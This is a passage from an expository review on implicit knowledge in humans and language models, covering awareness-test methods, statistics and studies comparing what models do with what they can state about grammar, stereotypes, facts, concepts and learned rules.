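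With both criteria, the experimenter doesn't have to work out which rule people are using, so there is less risk of asking about the wrong one. But people differ in what they call a guess, and someone who is slightly confident may still say they are guessing. The zero-correlation criterion also depends on finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy, and a study with too little data can easily miss one that exists.

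Confidence is also only loosely related to the ability to explain a judgement. Native speakers are often certain that a sentence is ungrammatical but unable to say why. Dienes and Ryan Scott later distinguished knowing that a judgement is correct (judgement knowledge) from knowing what makes it correct (structural knowledge). Confidence ratings measure only judgement knowledge.

Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure (1991) is based on the assumption that a response on any test may reflect both knowledge that a person can control and automatic influences. Jacoby therefore compared a condition in which the two work together with one in which they conflict. In the sequence task, the experimenter would first ask people to reproduce the sequence they were trained on (inclusion) and then to press keys while avoiding that sequence (exclusion).

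Let *C* be the probability that controlled knowledge supplies the next position in the trained sequence, and *U* the probability that an automatic influence does. Under inclusion, people produce the trained position if controlled knowledge supplies it, or if controlled knowledge fails and the automatic influence supplies it. Under exclusion, they produce it only if controlled knowledge fails to warn them and the automatic influence supplies it. The probabilities of producing it are therefore

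*I* = *C* + *U*(1 − *C*)

*E* = *U*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C* = *I* − *E*, and then *U* = *E*/(1 − *C*). Suppose people produce the trained position 70% of the time under inclusion and 40% under exclusion. Then *C* = 0.30 and *U* = 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. An untrained person who chose at random among the other three positions would have *C* = 0 and *U* = 0.33, so the estimate of *U* has to be compared with 0.33, not zero.

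The equations assume that controlled and automatic influences are independent and that each has the same strength in both conditions. If both tend to supply the response at the same positions in the sequence, the estimate of *U* is too low. Results from this method are also mixed. Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans (2001) found that people trained with no pause between each response and the next signal kept producing the trained sequence while trying to avoid it. Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks (2004) could not reproduce this.

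Process dissociation measures control over knowledge, which is separate from the ability to describe it. A person may be able to avoid a sequence without being able to describe it. If a language model is asked for chess moves that a beginner would not make and can produce them, it can use its knowledge of beginners to follow instructions but may still be unable to state it.

### Small samples and selected subjects

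In most of these experiments, the evidence that people lack awareness is that their score on a test of it doesn't differ significantly from chance. A small experiment can easily give that result even when people know something. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined how often this had happened with one popular task, in which people search for a letter T among many Ls and some of the arrangements repeat. People get faster at finding the T in the repeated arrangements, but when they try to pick out those arrangements at the end, they usually do not score significantly better than chance.

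Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 statistical tests of awareness from 73 such studies. If nobody had been aware of anything, about 5% of the tests should have been significant, but 21.5% were. They could calculate an effect size for 96 of the tests, and the average was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The typical experiment had 16 participants, which gives about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An experimenter would need 84 participants to detect it 80% of the time.

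Such a small effect on awareness could still account for the large effect on search times. Search times come from hundreds of trials, while the awareness test often has about 24. People also seem to learn only a few of the repeated arrangements. In a simulation of people who recognised 2 of 12 repeated arrangements perfectly and guessed on the rest, the awareness effect was only 0.44 standard deviations.

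These results don't show that every subject was aware. Vadillo and colleagues calculated how strongly each test favoured awareness over its absence. Most favoured absence, though never strongly, and a smaller number strongly favoured awareness. The individual null results are therefore poor evidence that people knew nothing about the arrangements.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only people who score at or below chance on the awareness test. If those people still perform well, it seems they must have learned unconsciously. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed with a simulation that this doesn't follow. Each simulated person had an amount of knowledge *S*, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. Their performance *X* and awareness score *Y* were

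*X* = 100*S* + 30*e₁*

*Y* = 0.3*S* + *e₂*

where *e₁* and *e₂* are independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both scores depend on the same knowledge, so the simulation contains no separate unconscious knowledge. But among 200 simulated people, those who scored zero or less on awareness had an average performance score of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group. An analyst who didn't know how the data arose would probably conclude that these people had learned a lot unconsciously.

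The selected people got low awareness scores largely because of bad luck (a negative *e₂*), which doesn't affect their performance scores. This is regression to the mean. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages, a group's expected performance is its awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two measures. The correlation in the simulation was 0.28, so a group 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness should be only about 0.36 standard deviations below average on performance. If the awareness test were a coin toss, half of the people would count as "unaware" and would perform as well as everyone else.

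The guess criterion has a related weakness, because it selects trials on which people report that they are guessing. Those reports are noisy too, so people will have had some usable awareness on some of the selected trials. Experimenters avoid this problem if they don't need to select anyone. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019), in *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, trained people on four grammars with feedback after each of 480 judgements. For the two simplest grammars, none of the 30 participants could report any part of the rules, so there was no need to select anyone. The other problems remain, since the participants may have been relying on letter pairs.

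### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a subject judges whether 200 strings are grammatical and gets 150 right, or 75%. The experimenter then asks 20 two-choice questions about the rule, and the subject gets 12 right, or 60%. The subject may seem to know more than they can report.

To see whether that's justified, we can calculate a 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. For a proportion *p* of *n* answers and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

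[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The subject answered 12 of 20 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The subject may have been guessing (50%) or may have been as good at the questions as at the task (75%), so these data don't show a dissociation between the two.

If the subject instead gets 120 of 200 questions right, the score is still 60%, but the interval shrinks to about 53% to 67%. The whole interval is now above chance and below the interval for the task, which is about 69% to 80%. The questions brought out some of the knowledge, but less than the task did. The gap could mean that some of the information doesn't affect the answers, or that the questions were harder or less clear. We can't find out which by asking more questions.

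A claim that the subject can't answer at all requires a score close to chance and a narrow confidence interval. If the subject gets 100 of 200 questions right, the interval is about 43% to 57%, which still allows for a little knowledge. With 1,000 of 2,000 right, it is about 48% to 52%. But few people would answer 2,000 questions about letter strings, and those who did would probably learn something from them.

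### What changes when the subject is a model

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties with a language model, most usefully by resetting its memory. In one study of how people come to like pictures that appear alongside other pictures, subjects seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings when asked only at the end, but 77% when also asked during training, probably because the questions drew attention to the pairings. With a model, a researcher can run two copies from the same state and give one the task and the other the questions, so neither test affects the other.

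Researchers can also prevent forgetting during a test by returning a model to its earlier state before each question, which they can't do with people. In 1989 Michael Stadler trained four people on a task in which earlier positions determined the last position of each sequence. They got faster, but when he asked them to predict the last position, they were right in only 46 of 192 attempts, where chance was 48. This seems to be strong evidence of knowledge they couldn't use to predict, though Stadler gave no feedback during the 48 sequences that each person saw in the prediction test, and Shanks and St. John suggest they may have forgotten what they had learned by the end.

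Models can also answer almost any number of questions, so researchers have little excuse for tests as small as those Vadillo and colleagues reviewed. The questions must differ in substance, because asking one question 2,000 times precisely measures how the model answers that question, not what it knows about the rule. Researchers can also repeat the error of selecting "unaware" subjects. If they collect only the prompts on which a model gave a wrong explanation and then find that it performs well on them, they may just have selected prompts on which its explanations were wrong by chance.

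Finally, researchers can plant a rule in a model as a positive control, a case in which they know the knowledge is present. But if they train a model on examples that follow a rule and it then fails to state the rule, they can't tell whether the questions were bad or the model really can't state it. To check the questions, they need a second model that can state the rule, for instance because its training text described it. This second model should also follow the rule only about as reliably as the first, because a question that detects strong, well-rehearsed knowledge may miss the weaker knowledge behind a 75% score.

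Like Reber's subjects, the model may learn something simpler than the planted rule, so researchers still need test cases where the two give different answers.

### Language models on the same tasks

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave three artificial-language experiments to two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini. The models learned in context, meaning from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. After each experiment, Ma and Xu asked the models about the patterns. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than about current models.

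In the first experiment, the models read short texts containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns took the regular plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used *-ka* 75.6% of the time and gpt-4o 41.7%, compared with 65% for human adults in the original study. When asked how it had chosen, o3-mini named *-ka* as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. gpt-4o recognised that there was some regular pattern in 6 of 15 runs, but it never identified the ending correctly.

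This result may not be a case of gpt-4o using a rule that it can't state, because the model may have been copying a common ending without treating it as regular. If so, a question about the regular pattern was the wrong one to ask. The 15 runs are also weaker evidence than results from 15 people would be. Ma and Xu used three orderings of the texts with five runs each, and set gpt-4o to pick the most probable token every time, so runs with the same ordering were probably almost identical.

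The second experiment comes closer to a dissociation between judgement and verbal report. Its language had two classes of content words, each with its own marker words, so "alt deech" was correct but "erd deech" was not. After 24 example sentences, gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical test sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, even those whose only fault was a wrong marker. Its judgements therefore depended on the pairings of markers and words, or on something that coincided with them. It could describe the difference between markers and content words, but it consistently failed to say which markers went with which words, and it couldn't correct sentences with the wrong marker.

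As with Reber's subjects, the most likely explanation is that gpt-4o relied on many separate word pairs rather than a rule about classes. Every correct phrase is a pair of adjacent words, so it could reject a wrong pairing because it had never seen those two words together. Ma and Xu asked about the general pattern but did not test whether gpt-4o could recognise the pairs.

The other model, o3-mini, had almost the opposite result. It rejected nearly every test sentence. In many runs it explained that it had compared each sentence with the examples and counted any deviation as an error, which fits its answers. But when asked to correct faulty sentences, it almost always succeeded by referring back to the examples. Here the questions revealed knowledge that the judgement test had missed.

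For the third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two simplest grammars from Alamia and colleagues' study. Both models improved over 120 judgements with feedback and, like people, did better on the easier grammar. They also answered more questions about it correctly. Ma and Xu describe these questions as a test of implicit knowledge, whereas Alamia and colleagues had used them to measure explicit knowledge. This difference matters because a correct answer to a question about the rule is evidence that the model can report it. Ma and Xu also replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones, which gave the models a harder test than the human participants had.

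These experiments test whether models learn from examples in a similar way to people, but they provide little evidence about whether models can report what they learn. Nothing in the design discouraged the models from working out rules. The opening instructions for the first experiment listed a learning round, a test and some questions at the end. o3-mini also generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, so it may have written out a rule and then applied it. The examples could also remain in a model's input while it answered, so it could consult them, which Reber's subjects could not do.

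A better test of report would start from gpt-4o's behaviour in the second experiment. Researchers could give one copy several hundred judgements and another copy several hundred questions about which of two phrases, such as "alt deech" and "erd deech", fits the language. If the second copy was as accurate as the first, the apparent dissociation would come from the original questions. If the second copy scored near chance, but a model that had read a description of the pairings did well on the same questions, that would be good evidence that gpt-4o was using information it couldn't report.

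## The same knowledge tested by behaviour and by question

Researchers have compared how finished models behave with how they answer questions about several kinds of knowledge, including grammar, stereotypes, facts and other people's beliefs. Some models do better on the task than their answers suggest, while others answer correctly and then fail to apply the answer.

### Grammar

The sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature being tested. There are two ways to find out whether a language model distinguishes them.

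Direct measurement compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences themselves. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "Every child" occurs in both sentences and cancels out, so if each word is one token, the difference in log probability is

Δ = log P(has | Every child) − log P(have | Every child) + log P(studied | Every child has) − log P(studied | Every child have)

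Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.001, and gives "studied" 0.002 in both cases. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the other, so Δ is positive and the model gets this pair right without being asked to judge either sentence.

The other method is to show the model both sentences and ask which is better English, "1" or "2". Experimenters usually compare the probabilities of these two replies. Some models favour one reply whichever sentence it stands for, so experimenters ask again with the sentences swapped. If *s* is the model's preference for the grammatical sentence and *b* its preference for the reply "1", both measured in log probability, the two orders give *s* + *b* and *s* − *b*, and averaging them removes *b* and leaves *s*.

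In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried both methods on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as asking the model. The answers matched the probabilities less closely as the prompts became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation, because the model also has to interpret the question and report the result. In the terms used for human experiments, the question may fail the sensitivity criterion.

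Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands, and have long known that they can hide what young children know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (weights). On both grammar and word prediction, the advantage of direct measurement shrank as models got larger. They also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its direct word predictions soon levelled off at a high value, while its answers to the question "What word is most likely to come next?" improved more gradually. Testing the model only with the question early in training would have missed an ability it already had.

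Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found that those with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate under direct measurement, while larger ones were more accurate when asked. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 when two tests agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It corrects for chance because two tests that are each right on 90% of pairs will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

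Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reveal anything specific to that model. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict the probabilities of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. They infer that models use different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to produce sentences. They acknowledge that this is a null result, and noisy answers would make a small advantage hard to detect.

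The gap still exists in small models of the current generation. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend and nothing to anyone else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Every model beat chance under direct measurement, and the smallest did significantly worse when asked. However, three of the larger Gemma models did much better when asked to choose between the sentences, and the best of them scored 95.3%.

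Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities of such sentences are a poor guide to what the models know about stress. To test this, he marked the stressed word with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to produce. As he predicted, accuracy fell more under direct measurement than when models chose between sentences. Direct measurement can therefore miss knowledge too, because a sentence's probability depends on style as well as grammar and meaning. These results don't cover the largest commercial models, because most developers don't give researchers the probabilities needed.

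### Stereotypes

GPT-4 did well on the bias tests available in 2024. When the text did not settle a question about people from different groups, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with words. The models received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels after each.

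In one reply, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were sciences. Bai and colleagues score the association by adding these two proportions and subtracting 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. Across the eight models, they found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

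They also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". It was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

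The statement about managers and the word task require different information, so GPT-4's answers don't show that it has stereotypes it can't report. The statement is a claim about women, but a model can do the word task using only what it has learned about which words occur together. Since it has to label every word, it has little other information to use. A person who knows a stereotype and rejects it might well give the same answers as GPT-4 on both tests. To meet the information criterion, the experimenter would have to ask which subjects people stereotypically associate with girls, and a model trained on human text could very probably answer.

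The decisions are better evidence because nobody asked GPT-4 for associations. The matching question would be how it expects to assign the workshops. If it predicted an even split but kept giving Julia the wedding workshops, it would have a tendency that it couldn't or wouldn't report.

A reluctance to endorse stereotypes, learned in training, probably explains part of the result. Developers had trained all eight models with human feedback, which tends to discourage agreement with offensive statements, and a list of words to label looks quite different from such a statement. The models refused only about 20% of the decision tasks. However, a model that is only reluctant to endorse stereotypes should still be able to recognise them in its own output, and GPT-4 largely failed to do so when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its responses.

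*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports a different outcome with ChatGPT. When prompted to reconsider its word pairings, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in them. So it could state the stereotype, but the prompt hinted that something was wrong, and ChatGPT could have recognised a familiar pattern in its own text without access to what had produced the pairings. Researchers could learn more by comparing a model before and after training on human feedback. If the model endorsed the stereotypes before this training and rejected them afterwards, but paired the words in the same way both times, that would be good evidence that the training had changed its answers but not its associations.

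### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Stereotypes are a difficult case because the question and the task rarely concern exactly the same thing. With facts, researchers can test the same content both ways. For example, a model might complete a Wikipedia passage with the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

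In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as encoded if most of the model's replies were correct on at least one of the two tasks. They counted it as known if most replies were correct on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two were direct, such as where Oasis first played, and two were reversed, such as who first played at the Boardwalk.

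Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without intermediate reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most of these models' factual errors come from failing to access knowledge rather than from lacking it.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the scoring, because a fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. A model that passed each of the six tests with probability 0.9, independently, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. In practice, a model that succeeds with one wording usually succeeds with another, so the effect must be smaller. But some of the reported gap would appear even if the original passage made no difference.

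Comparisons between questions of the same kind avoid this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary for Google Research, takes this as evidence that models encode the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

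Another explanation is that the model, given Oasis as an option, can check where each band first played, which requires only the direct form of the fact. Multiple choice would then turn a reverse question into several direct ones. The result shows that the model has information missing from its open answers, but not that the information is stored in both directions.

With intermediate reasoning, models built for it recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models retrieved these facts rather than deducing them, because each involves only a single step. This seems plausible, although the models may have answered just one of the four questions wrong for some facts, in which case a slight improvement would move those facts into the known group.

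Other researchers have used probes to find information that is missing from a model's answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might elicit the information in some of those cases too.

### Concepts that a model can explain but not apply

Ryle's stupid chess player could recite every maxim but still played badly. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) reported something similar in language models and called it Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked about the word.

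Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even then they often made mistakes when sorting examples of the concept, writing new ones or editing them. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is weaker evidence that they can use the concept.

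Applying a concept can also be harder than defining it. A model can define a rhyme scheme by reproducing one of the many definitions in textbooks, but to fill in a missing word it has to find one that both rhymes and fits the meaning of the line. GPT-4o's verdict on its own poem is more interesting because it suggests that the model could use the rule to judge a line even though it had failed to use it to write one.

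There is similar evidence about models' knowledge of people. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues released SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying for it would be reasonable. GPT-4o scored about 96% on what the characters knew, 50% on what they would do and 15% on whether their behaviour was reasonable.

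Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on the same problem in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and Llama must have been favouring the wrong answer. It may, for instance, have predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do, a kind of error that Saxena and colleagues found when they reviewed the models' mistakes.

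The 99.4% may also be misleading. In every story, the character is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answered "not aware" would get every mental-state question right without working out what anyone knows. Ruling this out would require matching stories in which Mary does know, for example because she can see the mould through a clear packet.

Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Brief fine-tuning on a related question raised it to 69.7% with the reminder, but only to 37.1% without it. Llama could apparently make some use of the information when it was in the prompt, but often didn't use it otherwise. Worked examples raised accuracy on behaviour predictions to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

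The gap also varied a lot between tests. It was small on OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters. On DynToM, in which mental states change over time, one model did better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the states. Even when given tables of the characters' mental states, the best model scored only 42.2% overall on this test, so lacking that information can't be the only problem. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the models lack some ability or just fail to use it, and whether larger models have the same gap.

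In these tests, the model still predicts behaviour by answering a question about a character in a story. It might fail such a question yet respond sensibly to a real user who is unaware of something, or the reverse.

### Separating access from difficulty

When an AI model does worse in one format than in another, the weaker format may not give it access to the information, or may just be harder. We can't tell which from the two scores, as a simple model of test performance shows.

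Suppose a model has the relevant information for a proportion *k* of two-choice questions. Let *a* be the probability that this information reaches the process that produces the answer, and *d* the probability that the model copes with everything else the question requires, such as interpreting it. If the model guesses whenever any of these fails, its accuracy is

*A* = *kad* + (1 − *kad*)/2 = (1 + *kad*)/2

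Suppose the model's behaviour indicates that *k* = 0.8, and it answers 70% of the questions correctly. Then *kad* = 0.4, so *ad* = 0.5. This could be because the information reaches the answer only half the time and the question causes no difficulty (*a* = 0.5, *d* = 1), or because the information always reaches the answer but the model can handle only half the questions (*a* = 1, *d* = 0.5). Asking more questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of *ad*, but would not separate *a* from *d*.

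A positive control can separate *a* from *d*. The experimenter puts the needed information into the prompt and asks the same questions, so that *k* and *a* are both 1 and accuracy depends only on *d*. If the model now gets 90% right, *d* = 0.8, and *a* in the original test was 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so some information was failing to reach the answer. If it gets only 75% right, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, so difficulty alone explains the original score. This assumes that supplying the information doesn't make the rest of the task easier, which is often doubtful. For example, if the prompt states the answer almost word for word, the model can copy it.

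Saxena and colleagues' reminders and tables work roughly like this control. Performance on DynToM stayed poor with the tables, so a wrong answer there is weak evidence about whether the model has access to the characters' mental states.

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation when both formats are accurate overall but give different results on particular sentence pairs, as in Song and colleagues' study of grammar. These differences could still be random errors. Researchers can check by rewording the question many times to see whether the model keeps getting the same pairs wrong. If it does, and direct measurement gets those pairs right but consistently fails on others, the model is probably using different information in the two formats.

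## Whether models can state rules they learned from examples

In most paired tests, researchers can only guess which information a model's performance depends on. They can reduce the guesswork by choosing a rule themselves, generating examples from it, checking that the model has learned to follow it, and then asking the model to state it. The rules in these experiments concern words, places, games and texts, not the model's own dispositions.

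### Sorting short strings of words

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) wrote 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", for sorting strings of about five words or digits. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results are dated, but the design is still useful.

Each prompt contained labelled strings followed by an unlabelled one, and the model had to label the last string "True" or "False". On ordinary strings, a model that responds only to lower-case "lizard" scores the same as one that ignores case. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also altered the strings in 15 ways. For example, they changed the case of the key word, misspelled it, translated it, or inserted an instruction to label the string "True".

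At first, GPT-3 exceeded 90% accuracy on only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule, and better prompts didn't help. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 ordinary examples and kept ten rules on which it then made no mistakes. After further fine-tuning on 500 altered examples, it exceeded 90% accuracy on all ten, for both ordinary and altered strings.

They then gave this model labelled strings and asked it to state the rule in its own words. It was never correct in 200 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 only goes up to about 2%, so this null result is much more precise than those from small human experiments. Next, they trained the model on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still failed every time on seven of the ten. On the other three, it scored 5%, 15% and 40%.

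Many of the wrong statements were partly right. When the rule was that the string ends with "sharp", the model wrote that the string contains "sharp" and a noun, so it had identified the word that mattered. It did better when it only had to choose between two statements, beating chance on about half the rules. But for rules of the form "does not start with the word W", it chose the correct statement only 8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was biased toward the wrong option. After practice on questions about other rules, it scored 73% on rules of this form, which suggests that the 8% came more from how it handled the question than from what it knew.

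Larger models did better without any fine-tuning. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3 and 1% for Curie, a smaller model. But Sherburn and colleagues asked each model only about the three kinds of rule it followed best, so GPT-4 would probably have scored lower on the full set. GPT-4's developers had also trained it to follow instructions, which may explain part of its higher score.

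Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may not have been reporting how it sorted the strings, because it could still see the labelled strings in its prompt and may have based its answer on them. They also suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have done little more than add a simple classifier to GPT-3's final activations. The model would be unable to describe such a classifier.

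### Naming a city from distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave a little evidence about a hidden fact. They then asked the models to state the fact without intermediate reasoning, and left the examples out of the prompt so that the models could not refer to them.

In one of their five tasks, the researchers hid the identities of five cities, including Paris, behind labels such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. On its own, this distance puts the city on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third usually decides between them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances,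 so the model couldn't just match a figure from its pretraining.

GPT-3.5 was trained on distances between cities identified only by labels and other cities. After about 5,000 examples per labelled city, it predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned to answer questions about food. When the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the food common in the labelled city an average probability of 57%. None of the training examples mentioned food or named the labelled cities.

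The models were less accurate about distances to nearby cities, probably because they had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training examples. A model could therefore correctly identify City 50337 as Paris and still give the wrong distance from it to a nearby city. Testing only these short distances would have missed knowledge that the model could state.

In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions from single input-output pairs. It could often write a definition such as *x* + 14, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In a third task, it learned whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even, and then assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of each hidden digit.

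The fourth task produced the clearest gap between what the model could do and what it could state. The researchers chose two functions, for example *x* − 1 and 3*x*, and each training document applied one of them to three numbers without naming it. GPT-3.5 learned to produce these outputs almost perfectly, but it did only somewhat better than the baseline, and still poorly, at identifying the two functions in a multiple-choice question. The question may have been harder to understand because the functions had no names. A question about City 50337 can use the label from the training examples, but this one had to refer to the training task in some other way.

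In the last task, GPT-3.5 learned from the results of individual coin flips, and its most likely answers often failed to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. However, models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had learned about.

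GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tried with both. On three of them, GPT-4 had learned the training task no better, so it did better there because it was better at answering the questions. These results don't establish that size was the cause, since the models may differ in other ways.

These successes are compatible with GPT-3's failure to state sorting rules. City 50337 was the same place in every example, so a model could learn a fixed fact about it. The key word in GPT-3's task changed from prompt to prompt, so fine-tuning taught the model a general procedure for sorting strings, which may be harder to put into words than a fact. GPT-3 was also an older model.

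### Winning a game without stating its rule

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a text adventure called Hero's Journey. The player reads accounts of how earlier warriors defeated guardians and must then defeat a new one. In half of the eight versions, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. For example, if being a ranger adds 2 to the required weapon size and being a berserker adds 1, a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size 3. In the other half, class and role determine extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule.

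A player can also win by trying one option after another, so the score rewards efficiency. If trying every option takes *n* attempts and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

(*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

With five options, a player gets an efficiency of 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, about 0.38 on the second and 0 on the fifth. The final score is the average efficiency in the games won multiplied by the proportion of games won. The researchers also asked each model to describe the rule, and another model graded the description.

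Six models played eight versions, giving 48 pairs of scores. The rank correlation between playing efficiently and stating the rule correctly was 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for humans, though only seven people took part. For the versions about extra steps, the models' correlation was only 0.36, which could be due to chance. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a model's play depends on the rule it states, because stronger models may be better at both tasks.

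Some models scored well without stating the rule. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon, except that guardians with one particular role always require the same weapon. Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for its play in this version and 0 for its descriptions. A player who tried the four possible weapons in random order would average (1 + 0.33 + 0.11 + 0)/4, or about 0.36, so Gemini seems to have used something in the accounts.

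The model may still not have used the rule. Suppose a player first copies the weapon that worked against an ordinary guardian of the same class and, if that fails, the one that worked against a guardian with the same role. This player would defeat ordinary guardians on the first attempt and exceptional ones on the second. The test had equal numbers of each, so the player would average (1 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.67, without working out that one role overrides class.

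Zheng and colleagues found evidence of copying in two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, when they varied how many accounts the models received. In one version, both models did best with too few accounts to identify the rule, and worse with more. Their scores followed the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those mentioned in the accounts.

Guessing could explain other cases. In the same version, a player who tried the six possible weapons in random order would average about 0.29. All six models scored close to that, between 0.23 and 0.38, so their scores are little evidence of unstated knowledge, even though most got 0 for their descriptions.

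The opposite result occurred in one version about extra steps, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for its descriptions but only 0.03 for its play. It could partly describe the rule but almost never carried it out efficiently. None of these results cover the most capable models of 2026.

### When a "wrong" statement is true

The grader compares a model's statement with the designers' rule, so a model that copied weapons from similar guardians and said so when asked would get no credit, even though it had accurately reported how it played. Experimenters made the same mistake in the plural-noun studies of the 1950s.

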